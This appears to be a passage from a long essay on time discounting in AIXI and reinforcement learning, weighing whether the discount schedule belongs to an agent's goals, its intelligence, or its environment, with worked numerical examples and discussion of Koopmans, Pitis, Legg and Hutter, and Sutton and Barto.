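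When there are finitely many actions and percepts, continuity also implies that, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a step after which nothing that happens can change the utility of any history by more than $\varepsilon$. Every utility function allowed in this version of AIXI therefore has something like an effective horizon built in, so fully specifying the goal includes deciding how much the far future matters.

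This shows that the schedule can be part of the goal, but not that it has to be. Moving the weights into the rewards that the environment sends is equally valid mathematically, so the choice needs further support.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Shane Legg, co-authors of a formal measure of intelligence, come close to endorsing the goal view. One of the assumptions they list behind AIXI's optimality is that somebody has specified a time horizon or discounting scheme "for the optimization objective". In their account, the reward function is part of the unknown environment, so the horizon or discounting scheme is the only part of the objective that the designer has to supply. They also state that the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique optimal solution, which fits the goal view because AIXI theory can rank policies under a given objective but not the objectives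 themselves.

These are brief remarks in an informal overview, though, and don't make an argument about what a goal is. A trade-off with no unique solution could also be a convention, like the choice of units.

### Deriving the discount factor from preferences

Theorems that derive discounting from an agent's preferences also support the goal view. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) considered preferences between infinite programmes of consumption. Without assuming impatience directly, he proved that conditions such as continuity and the existence of a best and a worst programme imply it for broad classes of programmes.

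Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired technical gaps in this work and isolated its two central axioms. One is that the way a person trades off today against tomorrow does not depend on what they will consume from the third day on. The other, stationarity, concerns two programmes with the same first day. If someone drops that day and moves everything else forward by one, the programme that was better must still be better. Together with some technical conditions, the axioms hold exactly when the person values a programme $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ at

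$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho^{\,t-1}u(x_t)$$

for some utility function $u$ and a discount factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The person's preferences determine $\rho$ uniquely.

Stationarity makes the discount factor constant. Adding the same day to the start of two programmes does not change which is better, however many days are added, so each day of delay must shrink differences in value by the same factor. The axioms do not determine the factor's value. Someone with $\rho=0.5$ and someone with $\rho=0.99$ both satisfy them, as one would expect if $\rho$ describes a taste.

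Stationarity is a stronger condition than time consistency. With power weights of $1/t^2$, a reward of 0.4 at step 1 is worth more than a reward of 1 at step 2 (0.4 versus 0.25). If both rewards come one step later, the larger one is worth more (0.11 versus 0.10). This reversal violates stationarity, even though an agent with these weights never abandons a plan. People's choices also violate stationarity, and Bleichrodt and colleagues trace economists' interest in hyperbolic models to such violations.

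Koopmans's programmes involve neither chance nor actions. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to an agent that acts in an uncertain environment. Four of his seven axioms are the standard ones for maximising expected utility. The discount factor comes from the dynamic consistency axiom, which requires the agent to rank plans for what to do after an action the same way just before the action and just after it.

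Suppose that, just after an action, the agent values plan A at 10 and plan B at 4. Just before the action, it values "act, then follow A" at 6 and "act, then follow B" at 3. Because the two rankings agree, including on gambles between plans, a straight line must connect the two sets of values. Here it is

$$\text{value before}=1+0.5\times\text{value after}$$

The constant, 1, is the reward for the action, and the slope, 0.5, is its discount factor. In general, Pitis proves that the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\Pi$ is

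$$U(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[U(s',\Pi)]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. (This $\Gamma$ is a discount factor and has nothing to do with the normaliser $\Gamma_k$.) For the goal view, the important point is that the reward and the discount factor come out of the same preferences in the same step, as the two numbers that describe one line.

The discount factor can vary with the state and the action, and can exceed 1 for a while. Another axiom, horizon continuity, rules out a permanent lack of discounting. It requires that if an agent follows one policy for $n$ steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of never switching as $n$ grows.

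Pitis argues that the extra freedom is necessary. He imagines an agent that must walk along a cliff forever on one of three paths and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. He assigns values to several routes, and these values seem reasonable and satisfy all his axioms. But no fixed discount factor below 1 reproduces them, and a model with such a factor ranks two of the routes in the wrong order when fitted to the rest.

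In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) applied the method to goals in general. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that people can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as the agent's or its designer's preferences between probability distributions over histories, with no reference to the environment. They then ask when these preferences can be represented by a reward and a discount factor that may depend only on the latest observation and action (together, a transition).

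Four of their conditions are again the standard ones for expected utility. The fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, yields the discount factor. It requires that putting a transition $t$ in front of two futures shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$. Since preferences contain only rankings, the axiom has to express this as indifference between two gambles:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A$$

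Here $t\cdot A$ is future A preceded by the transition $t$. In the earlier example, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, but with the transition first they are worth 6 and 3. The gamble on the left gives a 2/3 chance of 6 and a 1/3 chance of 4, and the one on the right gives a 2/3 chance of 3 and a 1/3 chance of 10, so both are worth 16/3. If $\gamma(t)=1$, both gambles have even odds, and the agent is indifferent to which future is delayed.

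Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some reward function and some discount function represent them. The preferences also determine whether the agent faces a discounted problem, one that ends, or one in which all times count equally. Their framework can represent a discount schedule that depends on the date if the observations include a clock. For example, if the reward at step $t$ has weight $1/t^2$, the discount factor is 0.25 at step 1 and about 0.98 at step 100.

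This argument depends on Bowling and colleagues' assumption that goals are preferences over histories, which already include any preference for having good things early. Someone who regards far-sightedness as a skill would object to that assumption, not to the theorem. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the results also don't transfer directly to AIXI, because they typically rely on assumptions about limited memory that don't apply to AIXI. Still, the results show that if preferences include attitudes to delay, a discount factor describes those preferences as much as a reward function does.

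### Patience and caution as separate preferences

Willingness to take risks is another attitude that people usually count as part of what an agent wants. *Decoupling Time and Risk* contains an example in which the two attitudes vary independently. An agent on a grid must commit to one of six targets, and the more distant ones take longer to reach. Most of the targets are gambles with two equally likely payoffs. The researchers combined three attitudes to risk with two discount schedules and calculated the best target for each combination:

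| Attitude to risk | Geometric, $\gamma=0.8$ | Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| Moderately averse | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| Strongly averse | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

All six agents choose differently. Switching from geometric to hyperbolic weights makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target, but makes both cautious agents choose a more distant one. This happens because hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly later. Between the eighth and the twelfth move, for example, the geometric weight drops by 59 percent and the hyperbolic one by only a third, so the most cautious agent waits for a payoff of at least 30.

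Every value was calculated exactly, so none of these agents plans badly. Their choices differ because they have different objectives, and neither attitude can substitute for the other. But the paper also mentions other uses of discount factors, such as representing an unknown end date and making training more stable, so a real system may have a discount factor for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

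### Whether an impatient agent is making a mistake

David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. His idea leads to a simple argument for the goal view. The agent with $\gamma=0.95$ takes a prize of 0.8 although it could have 0.9 by waiting five more steps. It knows the size of both prizes, when they would arrive, and that it will still be there to collect the larger one. No further fact would change its choice, so if it has made no error in its calculations, its impatience must be part of what it wants.

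Many philosophers have still thought that impatience is a mistake. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, recalls that the remedy in Plato's *Protagoras* is to learn an "art of measurement", because near pleasures, like near objects, look larger than they are. This would make impatience a kind of misperception, and so a defect of intelligence. But the agent in the example correctly judges that 0.9 is more than 0.8 and still prefers to get the smaller prize sooner.

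Later philosophers objected to time preference without appealing to misperception. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that reason requires equal concern for all parts of one's life. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes John Rawls agreeing that a "mere difference of location in time" is no rational ground for caring more or less about something. On this view, it is arbitrary to prefer a pleasure only because it comes sooner. According to *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*, philosophers tend to object to impatience itself, while economists tend to call it irrational only when it makes people inconsistent.

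Meghan Sullivan gives the most developed recent defence of equal concern. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her book *Time Biases* relies largely on two principles: a rational agent always prefers that her life go as well as possible from now on, and her preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences. The agent with $\gamma=0.95$ seems to violate both, because it chooses 0.8 over 0.9 only to avoid a delay of five steps.

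A Humean can answer that each principle assumes what Sullivan needs to prove. Whether a life goes "as well as possible" depends on how one adds up its parts. If the parts all count equally, the impatient agent has chosen badly, but the dispute is about whether they do. The agent's plan is the best available by its own weights. Humeans also think that basic desires never rest on further reasons, so on their view preferring sooner to later is no more arbitrary than preferring pleasure to pain.

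The argument from arbitrariness also has consequences that many people won't accept. Most people would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, and few philosophers see anything wrong with that. Greene and Sullivan argued in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that anyone who rejects impatience should reject this preference as well, and concluded that people should be neutral about time altogether. Someone who finds the preference reasonable could instead conclude that location in time can matter.

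Equal concern also depends on a view of what a person is. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, admitted that a follower of Hume could reasonably ask why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. If the self is only a series of feelings, it isn't clear why a person should care more about other feelings in that series than about somebody else's. Derek Parfit held a related view of personal identity. Sullivan grants that on such a view it makes sense to care more about oneself tomorrow than about oneself in 2048. She rejects the view because she thinks persistence doesn't come in degrees.

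Equal concern is even harder to apply to AIXI. The philosophers are discussing a person's concern for their own welfare over a finite life, whereas AIXI's rewards need not be good for AIXI. If AIXI's future has no end, weighting its rewards equally also brings back the problem of ranking infinite totals. A fixed lifetime avoids this problem only by giving no weight to rewards after the last step.

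### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit thought that some patterns of concern over time are irrational even if they involve no factual error. His example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those he will have on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

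In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) discusses this man because he seems to pose a problem for the orthogonality thesis. If such a preference showed a lack of intelligence, very intelligent agents couldn't have it. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. He replies that the thesis is only about intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, which the man could have in full. By the same reasoning, an agent with a steep discount schedule could be as intelligent as any other.

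The example is less suitable than it looks because the man's utility is not constant, as a reader objected in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *John Danaher on the Superintelligent Will*. On Monday he gives Tuesday a weight of 0, and on Tuesday he gives it full weight. His weights are therefore time-inconsistent, like those of a moving window, and do not form one fixed utility function. The commenter added that the man would never see a reason to change himself, because on other days caring about Tuesdays has no value for him, and when a painful Tuesday arrives it is too late.

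Bostrom's point still holds with a different example. Someone who gave no weight to what happens on Tuesdays, even while living through one, would be strange but consistent. They would have a single goal and could pursue it as skillfully as anyone else.

### What the view costs

Unless the goal view is limited in some way, it can treat any lack of foresight as a difference in goals. A chess program that looks only one move ahead and loses could count as a perfect player of another game, in which the aim is to have the best position after one move. Short-sightedness could then never count as a lack of intelligence.

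A theorem by Pitis shows how far such relabelling can go. Take any agent that satisfies his axioms and has an optimal policy, and pick any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1. There is always a reward function that makes the same policy optimal with that discount factor. A factor of 0 means that the agent cares only about the next reward. In the growing-prize environment, these rewards would make such an agent behave exactly like the one with $\gamma=0.95$:

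| Steps waited so far | Reward for stopping | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The agent waits three times and then stops, considering only the next reward at each step. But to fill in the last column, the designer first had to work out the best plan under $\gamma=0.95$, so the rewards already contain the result of that planning.

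Bowling and colleagues have a similar worry about defining goals by behaviour. They cite John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If a goal is just a way of behaving, the only computation left is carrying out that behaviour, and they doubt that this is all intelligence involves. This is one reason they define goals as preferences over histories and leave the agent to work out what to do in its environment.

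This drawback matters most for the orthogonality thesis. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a version of the thesis partly by pointing to AIXI as a theoretical agent that could be superintelligent and have almost any goal. A critic might answer that AIXI with a one-step horizon is not superintelligent, since it would give up any future for slightly more reward now. A defender who counts the horizon as part of the goal can dismiss this objection, but only by definition, because on that view no difference in horizon can be a difference in intelligence.

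The view rests only partly on the definition, because it is a mathematical fact that the same prior and planning procedure can run with any discount schedule whose weights have a finite sum. The thesis also concerns only which combinations are possible, so it would still hold if more intelligent agents usually had longer horizons. The stronger claim that a short horizon is itself a lack of intelligence does threaten it. To answer that claim with more than a definition, a defender needs a way to identify an agent's schedule independently of its behaviour in one environment.

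The agents with $\gamma=0.95$ and $\gamma=0$ make the same choices in the table, but the axiom from Bowling and colleagues suggests comparing their preferences about what follows a step that will happen anyway. The agent with $\gamma=0.95$ usually cares which of two futures follows, while the agent with $\gamma=0$ does not.

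## The view that far-sightedness belongs to intelligence

On the goal view, a chess program that looks one move ahead and loses may simply be playing a different game well. Most people would sooner say that it plays chess badly. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that agrees with them. Their informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, the Legg-Hutter measure, gives an agent $\pi$ the score

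$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment is a test, and simpler tests count for more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it fails at almost everything except chess. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

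A reward adds the same amount to the score whenever it arrives. The growing-prize environment belongs to $E$ because the prize is always less than 1. The agent with $\gamma=0.99$ takes 0.9 there and the agent with $\gamma=0.95$ takes 0.8, so the more patient agent scores higher. On this measure, its patience makes it better at that test, even if it merely wants something different, as the goal view holds.

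### Why Legg and Hutter rejected a fixed horizon

Legg and Hutter first considered scoring agents by geometrically discounted reward. They point out that with $\gamma=0.95$, an agent will not plan further than about 20 steps ahead. This figure follows the rule of thumb $1/(1-\gamma)$, though about 36 percent of the weight still lies beyond step 20. They found any such limit unacceptable in a universal measure because every horizon is too short for some task. For example, a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

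They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each value of $\gamma$ would give a different one. Hutter's earlier intelligence order had this problem, since each choice of horizon produces a different order with a different version of AIXI at the top. The 2007 measure builds on that order but needs no horizon, because it restricts the environments instead.

Wanting a single definition is no reason to favour patience, since fixing $\gamma$ at 0.5 would also produce one. The view therefore depends on the argument about tasks, which in turn depends on what counts as solving a task. An agent with a five-step horizon fails at chess because the reward for winning comes at the end and counts in full. Under a discount schedule that gives almost no weight to move 60, an agent that loses on move 60 has given up almost nothing. Short horizons are certainly bad for reaching distant rewards,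 but they show a lack of intelligence only if one already assumes that distant rewards count.

### The playground slide

Legg and Hutter illustrate the value of looking ahead with a playground slide. At each step $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb, for no reward. An agent at the top slides down at the next step, whatever it does, and gets $2^{-k}$. The rewards halve at every step, which keeps their total below 1.

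Over the first two steps, resting twice earns $1/32+1/64$, or about 0.047, while climbing and then sliding earns $0+1/4$, or 0.25. Resting forever earns 1/16 in total, while alternating forever between climbing and sliding earns 1/3.

Legg and Hutter compare simple agents that keep a table of what followed each past action. One agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward at the next step, except that it acts at random 10 percent of the time. Climbing brings no immediate reward, so this agent rests, climbing only when it acts at random. A second agent has the same table but picks the action with the highest estimated reward over the next two steps combined, so it climbs. Legg and Hutter score the second agent as more intelligent, reasoning that it generalises the first in a way that comes closer to maximising total reward over all time, which is what their measure evaluates.

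This expectation about the whole set of environments is plausible, but Legg and Hutter don't prove it. In some environments, looking one step further ahead reduces the agent's reward. An agent that always maximises reward over the next two steps never collects the growing prize (unless a random action makes it stop), while an agent that maximises only the next reward takes 1/2 at once. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that for more complex agents, it is usually difficult to establish which scores higher.

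The slide also exposes only very severe short-sightedness. For an agent with geometric weights, climbing first is better when

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}>\frac{1}{32}+\frac{\gamma}{64}$$

which holds for any $\gamma$ above 2/15, or about 0.13. The agents with $\gamma=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.99$ both climb, so this example can't tell which of them is the more intelligent. And an agent with $\gamma=0.1$ that rests might have worked out the whole slide correctly. The table-keeping agent rests because its method never considers the second step at all.

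### Impatience as poor foresight

Some economists made a similar diagnosis of people. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in 1889 that people systematically underestimate their future wants, partly because they form only a patchy picture of what they will need later, and also because of weakness of will and the knowledge that life is short and uncertain. Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that our "telescopic faculty" is defective, so future pleasures look smaller to us than they are. Frank Ramsey, in his 1928 paper on saving, called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination".

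One of Böhm-Bawerk's causes, an incomplete picture of the future, is a failure of intelligence, but the others need not be. Someone with a weak will may judge correctly and then fail to act on that judgement, and someone who expects to die soon may be right.

Pigou's telescope resembles Plato's comparison of near pleasures with near objects, and the same reply applies, because an agent can judge future rewards correctly and still give them less weight. Poor foresight could still explain impatience in some people. If someone starts saving after picturing their old age in detail, poor foresight probably contributed to their earlier impatience.

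Economists have since moved towards the goal view. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the discount factor in economics as a basic part of a person's preferences, which an analyst estimates from their choices. But reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a tuning parameter. Discounting makes their algorithms converge because each update shrinks the differences between estimates of value.

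### A discount factor that belongs to the method

If the discount factor is only a tuning parameter, a low one can be a technical mistake. Sutton and Andrew Barto argue for this reading in the 2018 edition of their reinforcement learning textbook. Naik, Shariff and colleagues, including Sutton, extend the argument in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019).

They have in mind tasks with no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. An agent in a large world can't store a separate action for every situation, so it relies on function approximation, in which a compact formula, such as a neural network, determines its behaviour in many situations at once. If the agent could store an action for each situation, some policy would be best in all of them, but adjusting a compact formula to help in one situation often hurts in another. Ranking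 policies then requires a single number that combines all the situations.

An obvious candidate is the discounted reward from each situation onwards, averaged by how often the agent meets each situation. This average gives the same ranking whatever the value of $\gamma$, because each reward counts in full at the step where it arrives, $\gamma$ times as much from one step earlier, $\gamma^2$ times from two steps earlier, and so on, so every reward is multiplied by the same total, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

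Suppose a policy earns 0, 0, 3 repeatedly, an average of 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.5$, the discounted rewards from the three positions in the cycle are about 0.86, 1.71 and 3.43, which average 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the average is 10. For a given $\gamma$, discounting multiplies every policy's average reward by the same number, so the policy with the highest average reward ranks first whatever $\gamma$ is. Sutton and Barto conclude that the discount factor has changed from a parameter of the problem into a parameter of the solution method.

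Common algorithms don't maximise this average, though. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent chooses repeatedly between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 later. Suppose that either choice leads the agent around a loop of five steps and that the larger reward comes on the last step. The average rewards are then 0.2 and 0.4 per step. An agent that picks the action with the higher discounted value takes the smaller reward whenever $2\gamma^4$ is less than 1, or $\gamma$ is below about 0.84. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that for algorithms of this kind the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved", which is very nearly what the goal view claims.

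Another result they discuss supports the intelligence view more strongly. In each environment of the kind they study, there is a critical discount factor above which the best discounted policy also maximises average reward. This critical factor depends on how long actions take to have consequences. If the aim is to maximise average reward, then how far ahead to look is a fact about the world that an agent could discover or get wrong, depending on its intelligence. In practice the critical factor is hard to estimate, and many algorithms become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

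Researchers still disagree about what the discount factor is. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) accepts the case against discounting in tasks that never end. An older survey, *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), also finds discounting hard to justify in many realistic AI problems, except for economic problems and systems that might stop at any moment. By contrast, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that the discount factor "is part of the objective".

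Part of the disagreement comes from using $\gamma$ both to define the goal and to make training work. According to *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the aim is often total reward, and practitioners discount only because their methods work poorly otherwise, at the risk of a worse policy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that the factor should ideally come from the task, but notes that lowering it makes training more stable even if the objective contains no discounting. If a designer sets $\gamma=0.95$ to keep training stable, the resulting short-sightedness is a defect by the designer's own standard if they want total reward, but not if they value future reward at that discount.

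Sutton and Barto's argument doesn't apply to AIXI. AIXI can respond differently to every possible history, so it never has to trade one situation off against another. The averaging in their argument also assumes that the agent's starting point stops mattering in the long run. That assumption fails in some of the worlds AIXI has to handle, such as one where pressing a button once disables it forever.

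### A ranking that depends on the schedule

The main objection to the intelligence view comes from an example that Legg and Hutter themselves give. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning an average of 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps, the steady agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 steps, the steady agent has 900 and the explorer has 936.

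The explorer's total after $n$ steps, for $n$ above 80, is $16+(n-80)$, and the steady agent's is $0.9n$. These are equal at $n=640$, so the explorer leads only after 640 steps. With geometric weights, dividing by the total weight gives the steady agent a score of 0.9 and the explorer a score of

$$0.2+0.8\,\gamma^{80}$$

The explorer wins if $\gamma^{80}$ is greater than 0.875, which requires a $\gamma$ above about 0.9983. Other schedules give the following scores:

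| Schedule | Steady agent | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.95$ | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.999$ | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Power, $1/t^2$ | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Power, $1/t^{1.01}$ | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Even the agent with $\gamma=0.99$, the patient one in earlier examples, would prefer the steady agent's results by a wide margin. The $1/t^2$ schedule is surprising here, since Legg and Hutter call it a more promising candidate than geometric discounting because its horizon grows with age. But at step 1 the horizon hasn't grown yet, and less than 1 percent of the weight lies beyond step 80.

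Legg and Hutter say that which agent is better depends on how we value near and distant reward. Sometimes we want good results quickly, and sometimes we care only about the level an agent eventually reaches. If so, we can't tell from this evidence which agent is more intelligent until we have chosen a time preference. We therefore can't use the measure to show that one time preference is more intelligent than another.

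Hutter's intelligence order reverses in the same way. Two policies might behave identically except in the earlier example of the box with two buttons, where one presses left and the other presses right. The order ranks the left-presser higher if three steps of the lifetime remain and the right-presser higher if five remain, even though the policies themselves are the same in both cases.

Average reward per step favors extreme patience, though it might look neutral because it contains no discount schedule. It ranks the explorer first, by 1.0 to 0.9, and would do so however long the exploration lasted. Someone who needs results this year has no reason to accept it as the definition of competence.

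More patience does not always lead to more reward. *Why wait?* (2026) describes a model in which an agent holds a stock that grows by a factor $A$ at each step and can cash in any part of it at any time. If reward is proportional to the amount cashed in, the agent should cash in everything immediately when $\gamma A$ is below 1 and never cash in anything when it is above 1. With growth of 5 percent per step, an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ cashes in immediately, while an agent with $\gamma=0.96$ lets the stock grow forever and gets no reward.

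The Legg-Hutter measure has no discount parameter, but the reversal still occurs. The measure excludes the environment of the steady agent and the explorer as described, because two rewards of 0.9 already exceed the permitted total of 1, so someone has to shrink the rewards first. If the rewards shrink by 1 percent per step, the steady agent scores higher, and if they shrink by 0.1 percent, the explorer does. Legg and Hutter say that such rewards already include the time preference. They also concede that a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" that turns the state of the world into rewards. They say the limit on total reward would belong to that system, so in that model the limit that replaced discounting is part of the goal.

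*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents by a kind of election in which each environment votes for the agent that does better in it. It holds that choosing a discount schedule involves infinitely many arbitrary decisions, none with any known intrinsic relationship to intelligence. It therefore leaves these decisions open inside one abstract parameter, the ultrafilter, which determines which sets of environments can decide the election. The definition then contains no particular schedule, but it doesn't produce a single ranking of agents, because a different ultrafilter can favour environments whose rewards taper off at a different rate.

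### An agent that can serve any schedule

A defender can accept that rankings depend on the schedule and still hold that a patient agent is more capable, because it can do an impatient agent's job. Hutter gives this as his reason for preferring the universal discount, which weights step $k$ by $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $k$. These weights fall so slowly that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wants greedier behaviour can cap the rewards. If the cap at each step is low enough, the capped reward times the universal weight matches what a steeper schedule would have given, up to a constant factor, so the agent acts as if it had that schedule.

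The trick works much less well for making an impatient agent act patient. To make an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ act like one with $\gamma=0.99$, the designer has to multiply the reward at step $k$ by $(0.99/0.95)^k$, which is about 62 at step 100 and more than $10^{17}$ at step 1,000. If no reward can exceed 1, the designer has to start with minute rewards, and the multiplied rewards still eventually reach that limit. So there is a real asymmetry between patient and impatient agents. The trick also differs from the relabelling that Pitis's theorem allows, because the designer can cap rewards by date knowing only the date and the two discount schedules, while the relabelling requires finding the best plan before writing the rewards.

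The asymmetry establishes too little to support the reply. The patient agent serves an impatient schedule only if somebody else alters its rewards. If the growing prize is left unchanged, the agent with $\gamma=0.99$ waits eight steps, which is worse than waiting three for a user whose own schedule is $\gamma=0.95$.

One could instead build an agent that takes the discount schedule as an instruction and plans accordingly. It would surely be more capable than an agent whose planner can't handle long horizons, but AIXI's planner already works this way. If intelligence is the ability to serve whatever schedule an agent is given, the agents with $\gamma=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.99$ are equally intelligent. On this version of the reply, intelligence still includes the ability to look far ahead, but it has no connection to how much an agent cares about the distant future.

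The most demanding version requires a single policy that does well under every schedule, even though the agent doesn't know which one applies. Some environments nearly allow this. In the holiday example, where $\sqrt{l}$ days of work in a row earn $l$ days off, the best plan for a lifetime of 110 days is very different from the best plan for 10,100. But an agent could work for 10 days, take 100 off, work for 100 and then take the rest off. By day 110 it has a reward of 100, which is the maximum. By day 10,100 it has 9,990, only 10 short of the maximum. Finding this plan without knowing the lifetime is clever, and anyone could recognise that without first choosing between the two lifetimes.

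No such plan exists for the box with two buttons, because the first press is final. A policy that chooses at random gets an expected reward between those of the two buttons, so it falls short of the best choice for either lifetime. The agent has to favor one schedule over the other, however well it predicts and plans.

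## The view that time weighting belongs to the environment or to beliefs about it

The goal view and the intelligence view both treat the discount schedule as part of the agent, but time weighting could also come from the environment or from the agent's beliefs about it. An agent that cares equally about every step will still act impatiently if the environment makes later rewards smaller, or if the agent doubts that it will be around to collect them.

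### Rewards that shrink before they arrive

Legg and Hutter point out that discounting keeps the total reward finite and determines how much reward at one time counts relative to reward at another. They leave both to the environment, which must be reward-summable, meaning that its total reward can never exceed 1.

The algebra behind this is short. Suppose an environment pays $r_t$ at step $t$, and an agent gives that step the weight $\gamma_t$. Someone could instead multiply each reward by its weight before the agent receives it, so that the environment pays $r'_t=\gamma_t r_t$, and leave the agent without a schedule. Then

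$$\gamma_1r_1+\gamma_2r_2+\gamma_3r_3+\cdots=r'_1+r'_2+r'_3+\cdots$$

Every policy gets the same score either way, so the two arrangements rank policies identically. For the growing prize and a weight that falls by 5 percent per step, the rewards are:

| Steps waited | Original prize | Prize after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
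| 4 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The agent with $\gamma=0.95$ waits three steps for the original prize. An agent that weights all steps equally also waits three steps in the shrunken version, because 0.69 is the largest prize available.

The change has little effect on learning. An agent that knows the schedule can recover the original reward by dividing the shrunken one by its weight, unless the weight is zero. The universal prior changes slightly, because a program that shrinks the rewards must contain the schedule. If the schedule is computable and its weights are positive, this changes each environment's prior weight by at most a fixed factor.

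### Whether the parameter has gone or moved

Rewards in a particular environment still have to shrink at some rate, and whether the steady agent or the explorer ranks higher depends on that rate. Legg and Hutter suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to bound an environment's total reward, which reintroduces a discount schedule.

The full measure includes every computable rate, so no single rate has to be chosen. It contains the growing prize in its original form, a version that shrinks by 5 percent per step, another that shrinks by 1 percent, and so on. The shorter a version's shortest program, the more weight it gets. The measure's time preference therefore depends partly on the choice of universal computer, which determines the program lengths.

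Late steps also count for less and less in the measure as a whole. Across all environments, step $t$ contributes

$$c_t(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[r_t]$$

to the score of agent $\pi$, where $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[r_t]$ is the reward the agent can expect at that step in environment $\mu$. These contributions are never negative, and they add up to the agent's score. The score is at most 1, because the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ sum to at most 1 and no environment pays out more than 1. The contributions after step $n$ must therefore shrink to zero as $n$ grows. For any agent and any small $\varepsilon$, there is a step after which all its later rewards, in all environments combined, add less than $\varepsilon$ to its score.

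But no single step works for every agent. One agent might take the growing prize at step 1,001 and another at step 1,000,001, and each would collect almost 1. An ordinary discount schedule is stricter because the weight left after step $n$ limits what any agent can gain from then on.

This difference affects whether a best policy exists. Without a schedule, the growing prize has no best stopping time, even though the total reward can never exceed 1. When Lattimore and Hutter consider doing without discounting, they therefore require the expected reward still to come after step $t$ to shrink to zero as $t$ grows, at a single rate that holds for all policies. A bounded total doesn't guarantee this, and the growing prize fails the condition. An environment that meets it has something like an effective horizon of its own.

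Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant because rewards can express more complicated preferences than a list of weights can. For example, an environment could shrink rewards only while a certain door is open. But they note that a discount schedule gives the controller an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is. Without a schedule, the controller has to change the rewards, which is easy in a computer game and much harder if the rewards come from the outside world.

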